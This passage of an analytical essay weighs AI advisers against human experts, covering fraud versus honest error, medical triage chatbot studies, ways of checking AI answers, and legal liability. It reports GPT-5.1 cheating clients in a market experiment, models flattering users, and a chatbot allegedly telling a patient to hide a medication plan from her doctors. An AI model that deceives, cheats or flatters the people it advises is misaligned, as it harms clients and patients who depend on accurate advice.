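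For credence goods, the direction of errors is better evidence of fraud than their consistency. An AI adviser whose mistakes favour its operator deserves more suspicion than one whose mistakes are merely consistent, and the same is true of a garage.

### Whether an AI expert has a motive

The direction of an AI system's errors is grounds for suspicion only if the system can have something to gain. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this in a credence goods market where four copies of GPT-5.1 acted as experts and four as clients. Half the clients had a major problem. The cheap remedy cost the expert 2, the expensive one 6, and a solved problem was worth 10 to the client. Diagnosis was free and always correct, so an expert who chose the wrong remedy could not have been mistaken.

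The researchers either included or omitted a single instruction about what the expert should care about. The results below cover 16 rounds in markets where clients could not check the remedy or recognize an expert from earlier rounds. The first row comes from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's experiment with human participants.

| Expert | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Expert's profit per round |
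|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 73% | 79% | 2.36 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 61.5% | 2.04 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize its own payoff | 100% | 99.4% | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize the joint payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% | −0.82 |

Experts with no stated objective cheated nearly every client with a major problem, and their undertreatment rate was still 100 per cent when clients could verify the remedy.

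GPT-5.1 may have cheated because it was playing a role, so its cheating doesn't show that it is greedy. The prompts instructed it to pretend to be a participant in an experiment and to find a strategy for playing the game, and included a reminder that it had no legal duty to solve the client's problem. Even an expert with "no objective" was therefore playing a game for money, under rules that allowed cheating. Human participants also know that they are in a game, which is one reason to compare the rows, but they keep their winnings. The study also covers only one model.

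The more robust finding is that undertreatment fell from almost every case to fewer than one in fourteen when a sentence in the prompt named fairness or the joint payoff as the goal. Whatever motive these experts had came largely from their instructions, and in real use the business that offers the service writes those instructions. A garage, for example, has a reason to leave that sentence out, because in the table fairness lowered the expert's earnings by about 2 per round. Instructions to be fair raised earnings only when clients could verify the remedy. In that case, experts told to be fair earned 0.85 and those given no objective earned 0.69.

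Fairness did not make the experts entirely honest either. Many gave clients with a minor problem the expensive remedy, apparently because the cheap one would have left the client better off than the expert. They knew the diagnosis, so this is also fraud by the definition used here, even though they gained nothing from it.

### Where the motive lies

Ren and colleagues hold that the distinction between fraud and honest error applies to models much as it does to people, as long as "belief" means only a consistent answer. This definition works well for settled facts. If a model gives the correct poverty rate whenever it is asked directly but a different one in a press statement, the wrong figure is not an honest error. In the simulated markets, too, the system had the diagnosis and acted against it.

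A more cautious position is that the distinction between fraud and honest error applies to AI systems by degree. Many answers have no stable belief behind them, and the reported beliefs that Asad and colleagues collected for flagged answers range from almost zero to above 50%. Human experts also half-believe things, and the law has long dealt with people who did not care whether their statements were true. But a mechanic's half-belief about a gearbox does not usually change with the customer's name, as an AI system's may. A clear belief is also least likely to exist on hard and obscure questions, where clients most need advice, so comparing answers with beliefs fails where it would be most useful.

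On a third view, errors that training produces are neither fraud nor honest error. A model that guesses because tests reward guessing, or flatters because raters reward flattery, does not intend to cheat anyone, but its errors are not accidental either. Hägele and colleagues capture this by dividing bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers wanted, so a model that fits a bad objective perfectly has only the second kind. They see little of the second kind in their own tasks, but they worry that it would come to dominate wherever developers specify objectives badly, because other errors shrink as models improve.

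Like AI systems, human experts can make errors that come from past incentives, as when a doctor prescribes unneeded antibiotics out of a habit formed by profit. This suggests that training errors are better understood as having a distinct cause than as a third category beside fraud and honest error. Knowing that training caused an error does not establish what the system assesses as true. A model may give a flattering answer that contradicts its own answer to a neutral question, but it may also repeat a falsehood learned in training however the question is asked.

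A mechanic's belief about what is wrong with a car and any motive to lie about it belong to the same person, so evidence of one often helps to prove the other. With an AI system, the model may contain the correct diagnosis while the motive belongs to the developer who chose its training rewards or the garage that wrote its instructions, and they may not have known what the model would tell a particular client.

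An investigator can partly separate fraud from honest error in an AI system, much as researchers do with repair shops. If a garage's AI adviser recommends too many new gearboxes, she can give the same model the same symptoms without the garage's instructions. If the extra recommendations disappear, the instructions caused them, and courts know how to examine whether the people at the garage intended that. If they remain, the cause lies in the model, and she still has to find out whether its diagnosis changes when nobody mentions a sale.

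## What protects the client of an AI expert

If a garage's AI adviser recommends too many new gearboxes without being told to, changing the garage's prices will not correct it, because nobody is cheating. The client is protected only if someone or something exposes the error before he pays. Most of the evidence on how well such checks work comes from medicine.

### Stated confidence and abstention

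An AI system could show how likely its answer is to be right, or decline to answer when that likelihood is low. This protects the client only if the displayed confidence is accurate and he acts on it.

Doctors do seem to act on ratings of an AI's accuracy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the test score. The planted errors were also easier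 for the rating models to detect than errors would be in practice, because other models have no particular tendency to share an error that a researcher invented.

Patients are easier to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that in an experiment, an AI's explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If the two figures are on the same scale, explanations help lay people overall only when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. Asad and colleagues found that readers preferred to follow the more committed of two deceptive answers.

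The accuracy of warning lights has had a large test in Nairobi, where Penda Health, a chain of clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during the visit and rates each step green, yellow or red. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had independent physicians look for errors in the same notes:

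| Tool's final rating | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

A red light was a useful warning about diagnosis and treatment, but the colour was uninformative for tests. Even with a green light, one in five diagnoses was wrong. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since the physicians' agreement about whether a diagnosis was wrong was only 0.23 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

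Abstaining is safer than signaling that an answer is reliable, because it makes no claim. But the self-check that Kalai and colleagues added to GPT-5 left nearly half of the questions unanswered while removing most of the wrong answers. Abstention helps a client who has someone better to ask.

### Asking the same question again

A client can ask the system the same question several times and distrust answers that differ. This exposes errors like the different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but not a miscount that the system repeats every time.

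Recurring errors seem to be common in health advice from chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues had a language model play a patient who asks a chatbot how urgently to seek care. They ran each of the 30 combinations of ten medical scenarios and three chatbots ten times. In 26 combinations, the simulated patient reached the right decision either every time or never. Since 57.3 per cent of all decisions were right, the patient must have been wrong every time in 10 to 12 combinations. In those, asking again would have helped only if the wrong decisions differed.

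Rewording the question may expose more. Two human participants in the same study sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Anyone who had sent both would have seen that something was wrong. But a patient who leaves out the same symptom each time may get the same wrong answer however he phrases the rest.

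### Asking another model

A second model should help more if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, using a measure that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

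Suppose a client gets a second opinion from another AI model, and each model is right 80 per cent of the time. When the first model is wrong, the second exposes the error if it gives a different answer.

| How the models err | Errors of the first that the second exposes | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with random wrong answers | 93% | 2.0% |
| Independently, with wrong answers matching 60% of the time | 88% | 3.6% |
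| Correlation of 0.5, with random wrong answers | 80% | 5.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5, with wrong answers matching 60% of the time | 64% | 9.1% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, as it was for the two mechanics, because the 60 per cent figure describes only what happens once both models are wrong. But models tend to fail on the same questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such question, even if each model had been wrong 70 per cent of the time. A few of the shared "errors" came from faulty questions, so such measurements somewhat overstate the problem. Identical mistakes may also be rarer in ordinary use, because open questions can be answered wrongly in more ways than multiple-choice ones.

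Consulting more models does not remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a client could not have known which one.

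A client might ask a second model to check the first one's answer instead of giving its own, but if both make the same mistake, the check will seem to confirm it. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). The Colombian study concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from tying answers to source documents. Checking an answer against its source is like having somebody open the gearbox to check a mechanic's diagnosis.

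### A doctor who checks the AI

Many people would trust an AI system's advice more if a doctor approved it first. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how well doctors catch an AI's errors. The doctors had all taken a course on AI's strengths and weaknesses, and they could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half saw correct suggestions for all six cases, while the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six.

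The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors with correct suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic accuracy, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. It reports a fall of 14 points, probably after a statistical adjustment, since the raw gap is 11.6. If the wrong advice did harm only in the three cases that contained it, accuracy in those cases fell by about 23 points. Over all six cases, the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses fell more, by 18.3 points.

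AI-Rx attributes the gap between its two groups to AI exposure, but both groups had access to AI. The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap may be help that the group given wrong advice did not get. It does not show how the doctors would have done without AI. In the Columbia experiment, physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. The results may differ because the cases were different, since a doctor who would have recognized the disease anyway can more easily reject a wrong suggestion. If so, her review is weakest on cases that are hard for both her and the AI.

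### An AI that checks the doctor

At Penda, by contrast, the clinician decides first, and the AI then looks for mistakes. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. Because his heart was beating fast, AI Consult advised her to check it. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

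Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Managers had randomly assigned about half of the clinicians in each clinic to see the alerts, while the tool ran silently for the others. The reviewing physicians, who did not know which clinicians had alerts, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Diagnostic errors were 16 per cent less common with alerts, and treatment errors 13 per cent less common. The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 visits in 100 with alerts and 35 without, and treatment errors in about 49 with alerts and 57 without.

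The software alone achieved little. In the first month, clinicians who saw its red alerts left them unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same rate as the tool would have recorded for colleagues who did not see them. The managers then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with others. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent, and the reduction in errors became large enough to measure reliably.

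The effect may be smaller than reported. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff co-wrote it. The reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with alerts wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same chain that randomized 103 clinicians, enrolled 9,691 patients and tracked how the patients fared. Reviewers again rated the diagnoses better with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The use of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not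 reliably improve. The researchers conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

An expert panel in this trial examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92 per cent of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2 per cent unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered 72 per cent of these decisions unjustified, so it must have objected to many decisions to follow the advice only in part. The clinicians in Kenya rejected too much correct advice, whereas the doctors in Pakistan accepted too much that was wrong.

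### Patients on their own

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no clinician beside them. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in one of the ten scenarios, say which conditions might explain it and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three-quarters of the responses came from people randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest came from people who used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

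| | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Participants often left out symptoms, as in 16 of the 30 first messages the researchers read, and then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 39 per cent were relevant, so participants chose among the suggestions little better than at random. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, but both they and the chatbot users chose the right action about 43 per cent of the time.

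Bean and colleagues used models from 2024 and say that newer ones may do better on medical tests, though not necessarily with real users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases, varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways and compared the 960 responses with the urgency three physicians had assigned. The system recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) adds that the system recommended too much urgency in 64.8 per cent of non-urgent cases.

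Making the system more cautious would reduce missed cases but increase false alarms. As with the less skilled radiologist, who made more of both errors, the threshold cannot be the whole problem. In one case, according to Digital Health Insights, the system described signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. The finding was right, the advice did not follow from it, and nobody profited from the mistake.

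The advice also depended on how the user described the case. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times higher when the symptoms were played down. This would raise a 10 per cent chance of a less urgent recommendation to about 57 per cent. The system did recognize textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

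Neither study involved sick people. Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, argues that the decisive test is how well such systems sort real patients, which human clinicians currently do better (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). The American Academy of Family Physicians sees a use for chatbots in low-stakes tasks, such as explaining medical jargon and preparing questions for an appointment (*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*).

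### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues put 236 licensing-exam questions about the relevant conditions to their three models. In several scenarios a model scored above 80 per cent while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the answer right. Simulated patients were not a much better test. For any one chatbot, when simulated patients did 10 points better in one scenario than in another at choosing what to do, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming the condition, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. A test with real users would have found the problem. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a February 2026 study as the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which was already on the market.

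Monitoring after release has to rely on outcomes, and bad outcomes are rare. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers in the Kenyan trial, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. A simple trial of that size could just about detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. The operator of a popular chatbot has enough cases but no record of what happened to the people involved. About 40 million American adults a day use ChatGPT for health advice, according to OpenAI figures that Digital Health cites.

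Complaints protect clients poorly. If the error rates that reviewers found held throughout the first Penda study, clinicians made about 12,000 diagnostic errors in ten weeks, and staff filed 12 safety reports. Most of the errors were probably harmless, but patients also misjudge their care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9 per cent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent). An operator that judged quality by how few patients went to other clinics would have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

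Testers can judge an expert's answers by planting cases whose right answers they already know. Researchers needed actors and months of fieldwork to test doctors this way, whereas an AI system can answer a thousand such cases in a day, and an operator could repeat them after every update. But the tests cover only the faults that testers thought to plant and the messages they thought to write.

### One headache and every safeguard

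In one of Bean and colleagues' scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, extremely severe headache at the cinema. He may have a subarachnoid haemorrhage and needs emergency care. Suppose he tells a chatbot that his head really hurts, and it advises him to lie down in a dark room.

If staying at home with a haemorrhage does as much harm as 100 needless trips to hospital, the chatbot should advise rest only when it puts the chance of a haemorrhage below 1 per cent. A developer could build in that rule, but it would work only if the chatbot's estimates were accurate at that level, and one in five diagnoses that got Penda's green light was wrong.

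A man with a bad headache rephrases his question to a chatbot and adds that the pain came on within seconds. The chatbot now tells him to go to hospital, and the contradiction with its first answer should alone be enough to make him go. If he had only repeated that his head really hurt, he would probably have got the first answer again. Another company's model might not have helped him either. All three models in the study named a relevant condition more than 90 per cent of the time when they had the whole scenario. But no model can use a symptom that he has not mentioned, so if he left it out, even two models with entirely different training would both be wrong.

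Suppose he shows the chatbot's reply to a doctor instead. If she starts from that reply, she may agree that he should rest, as the doctors in Pakistan agreed with planted errors. If she first asks how the pain began, she will probably send him for a scan. A tool like AI Consult could catch her mistake if she recorded "sudden onset" but diagnosed migraine, though she would still have to act on the alert. If she had not asked about the onset, the notes would not mention it, and the tool might show a green light.

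Testing the chatbot on exam questions before release would not have prevented its error, because such questions include the symptoms that the user left out. Trials with ordinary users might have revealed the problem, and the developer could then have made the chatbot ask how quickly a headache began before giving any advice.

A chatbot may advise a man with a headache to rest in a dark room. If the headache is harmless, he recovers and may rate the advice highly. If a haemorrhage is causing it, he may be unable to complain, and the hospital may never learn that he used the chatbot. The chatbot's operator could find out what happened by calling users a week later, as Penda does with its patients, although about six in ten of Penda's patients did not respond.

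## Legal responsibility for wrong advice from an AI system

If a chatbot tells a man with a haemorrhage to rest and he survives with lasting damage, he may want compensation. He could sue a doctor for negligence if she had given him the same advice. A chatbot has no money and cannot be sued, so he must sue a person or a company and find a claim that fits what they did.

### Why fraud seldom fits

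When a chatbot gives a patient a wrong answer, usually nobody at the company knows about it. Tests like those of Ren and colleagues can show that a model departs from its own neutral answer, but the model is not the defendant, and to win a claim in deceit the patient has to prove what a human being knew.

A client misled by an AI system can sometimes find evidence of fraud by the people behind it. If a garage told its AI adviser to push new gearboxes, the written instruction is good evidence against the owner. Claimants can also examine what a developer told the public about its product. *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims, alleging that it had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard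 and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight more states filed on 14 October, which allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety and list dangerous medical advice among the harms. These allegations concern statements by people at the company, so they do not depend on whether the chatbot "meant" any of its answers.

A claimant in negligence or product liability need not prove intent. Under strict product liability, he need not prove carelessness either, only that a defective product hurt him. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal applied negligence law to a case in which the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and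 awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) turn this approach into a general rule. They treat an AI program as an agent that acts for people, creates risks and has no intentions of its own, and they would hold the people and firms behind it to objective standards. Courts can already do without evidence of a state of mind, either by presuming that a person intended the foreseeable results of his acts or by comparing his conduct with that of a reasonable person. Where a human defendant would be liable only if he acted knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would make an AI program's designers and operators liable if they acted unreasonably.

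This makes the rule stricter for AI systems than for people. The argument for the difference is that American law often protects speakers who are merely mistaken because fear of a lawsuit might otherwise stop people from saying true things, and a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

A firm's duty depends on its role. A firm that uses an AI agent is responsible for the agent's actions, as an employer is for an employee's. A firm that trains or supervises one must do so with care, and a firm that hosts one for the public must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. Replacing a human with an AI agent should not lower the duty of care. On this view, a garage whose AI adviser never asked about the leaking seal owes the client the same as if a mechanic had forgotten to ask.

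Ayres and Balkin apply the rule to false statements that damage someone's reputation. They compare the language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers must choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, keep updating the system and warn users, and a warning does not excuse a careless design. In one of their examples, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. So even under an objective standard, a careful developer can owe nothing for a false answer, and the client bears the loss from honest error, as is usual under negligence law.

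### Objections to the proposal

Ayres and Balkin assume there is always a responsible human to find. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations, and even the rivers and Hindu idols that some legal systems treat as persons, act through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has nobody in that position. The problem is serious for agents that trade or publish by themselves, but less so for advice, because a patient generally knows whose chatbot he used. It could still arise if he runs a free model on his own computer, since nobody hosts it or can update it.

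Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, disagree with Ayres and Balkin about intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept to a goal and formed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, responsibility could then fall on developers, deployers, integrators or users without the system becoming a legal person. This approach would keep a distinction that Ayres and Balkin largely give up, between a system that misreads a symptom and one that conceals it. But courts would have to apply the factors to systems whose beliefs may change with the wording of a question.

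It is also unclear whether a court should judge a system answer by answer or as a whole. Suppose that a chatbot and a group of doctors each advise 10,000 people with headaches. The doctors miss 30 haemorrhages, 10 of them through carelessness. The chatbot misses 20, all of which any competent doctor would have caught. If using a machine does not lower a firm's duty of care, the chatbot's operator pays for 20 patients and the doctors for 10, although the chatbot harmed fewer people. If the court judges the design as a whole, the operator may pay nothing to 20 patients whom a competent doctor would have diagnosed. Ayres and Balkin's essay supports both answers, because they reject a reduced duty of care but also compare the model to a product, whose risks a court weighs against its usefulness.

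Liability may also make useful information harder to get. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, predicts that developers who face broad liability will restrict what their models can say, starting with practical advice about problems such as tooth pain and leaking roofs. This would resemble defensive medicine. Ayres and Balkin reply that American courts don't give speakers extra protection just because others want to hear them. That answers a constitutional objection to liability, but not the practical objection that people would lose useful advice.

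OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If a restriction on its answers prevented one serious injury a week for every 10 million of them, and each injury costs a million dollars, it would save $30 million a week. If it also withheld a useful answer from one person in a hundred, three million people a week would lose one. Under Learned Hand's formula, the restriction is then worthwhile only if those answers are worth less than $10 each on average. Some probably are, but an answer that sends someone to hospital in time is worth far more.

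### Three suits over health advice

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 in what is reportedly the first lawsuit claiming that a chatbot's health advice directly harmed someone who sought it (Entrepreneur, *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*). OpenAI disputes its responsibility. Winters alleges that in June 2025 he told the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT about repeated dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and that it told him he was safe and could recover at home in a recliner (Legal Newsline, *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*). He says that after weeks of hardly moving, he was taken to hospital with blood clots in both lungs. He is suing for negligence, strict product liability, invasion of privacy and unfair competition, and alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without authority. He also wants a court to suspend OpenAI's consumer health products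 until independent auditors find them safe.

Winters's case shows how hard it will be to prove causation. According to the complaint, doctors blamed the clots on his immobility, which would make ChatGPT's advice the cause. Winters also says that he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and that ChatGPT attributed them to something else, which would make it a missed diagnosis. Both may be true, but they need different evidence. For the missed diagnosis, he must show that he would have seen a doctor in June and that the doctor would have recognized the disease.

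David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was then hospitalized with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). His lawsuit alleges unlicensed practice.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o gave her a day-by-day schedule, which no doctor had approved, for cutting her medication from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) adds that the chatbot allegedly advised her to hide the plan from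 her doctors. *The New York Times* counted at least 158 times that she raised concerns about it. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

OpenAI answers that Wan used an older model, since withdrawn, and that newer ones are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent help. Its spokesman said of the Winters case that ChatGPT "is not a doctor". WCBI's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment and put any use of the output at the user's "sole risk". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told reporters that disclaimers work up to a point, but that a chatbot's own statements may eventually contradict them. If ChatGPT did analyse Winters's scans and propose doses of prescription drugs, the terms' exclusion of diagnosis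 and treatment describes the product poorly.

The licensing argument appeals to claimants because they need not prove intent or compare the system with competent doctors. But the lack of a licence is weaker evidence of error. New York's highest court held in *Brown v Shyne* (1926) that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not show that he had treated his patient carelessly, although the legislature later changed the rule. An unlicensed adviser, like many of the village practitioners in India, may be right even when a licensed one is wrong. The argument would also apply to a chatbot that correctly told a patient to keep taking her epilepsy medicine.

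News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on any of the three suits. Other cases against OpenAI are further along. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and OpenAI again asked for dismissal in November (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

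### Whether wrong advice is a defect

An older case, *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), supports OpenAI's argument. In 1988 two people ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It also suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might count as a product.

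A chatbot resembles the book because it produces sentences, and the chart because it takes in a patient's symptoms and returns a recommendation, as an instrument does. Unlike the mushroom publisher, its developer cannot point to an independent author who made the mistake. The first important ruling came in a suit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

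A California judge made a similar distinction in June 2026, when upholding a jury's verdict that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) quotes the court's finding that Instagram's design caused harm "regardless of any of the content". That reasoning is hard to apply to medical advice, because a wrong diagnosis causes harm through its content.

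Lawyers for patients therefore look for a design decision behind the answer. Winters points to ChatGPT's memory, which stored that he was a pastor and allegedly led it to reassure him in religious terms. Wan's parents point to OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives its guidance on medical advice less weight. They argue that if OpenAI could set a fixed limit for copyright, it could have set one for medical advice. This is a good argument if the limit is narrow, such as a ban on schedules for stopping prescription drugs. A ban on all advice about medication would also stop the chatbot from warning patients not to quit suddenly. Neither argument helps a patient whose chatbot confused one illness with another and who can't point to a missing safeguard.

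Legislators could settle who is responsible for an AI system's wrong advice. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) describes a bill that would class chatbots as products, apply strict liability and require providers to ensure that using a chatbot does not injure the user. Neither house had passed it by November 2026.

### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and expressly covers AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company cannot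 exclude this liability in its terms of service.

The directive's preamble nevertheless says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the court held that this did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot that gave the same tip would be treated as software or as information. I think the answer should depend on whether the system applied the information to the user's own case. If a man describes his headache to software and it advises him to rest, the software is performing a function, and he can reasonably expect it to do so safely.

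Even on that reading, the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, not for wasted money. A driver who buys an unnecessary gearbox on an AI system's advice gets nothing under it. Like the penalty in the pricing models, the directive makes undertreatment expensive but does not penalize most overtreatment, so a developer can reduce its liability by sending everyone with a headache to hospital.

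A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed that a proven fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The driver with the gearbox therefore depends on the contract and negligence law of his own country.

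### Who should bear the loss

| Who pays | What they can do to prevent errors | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
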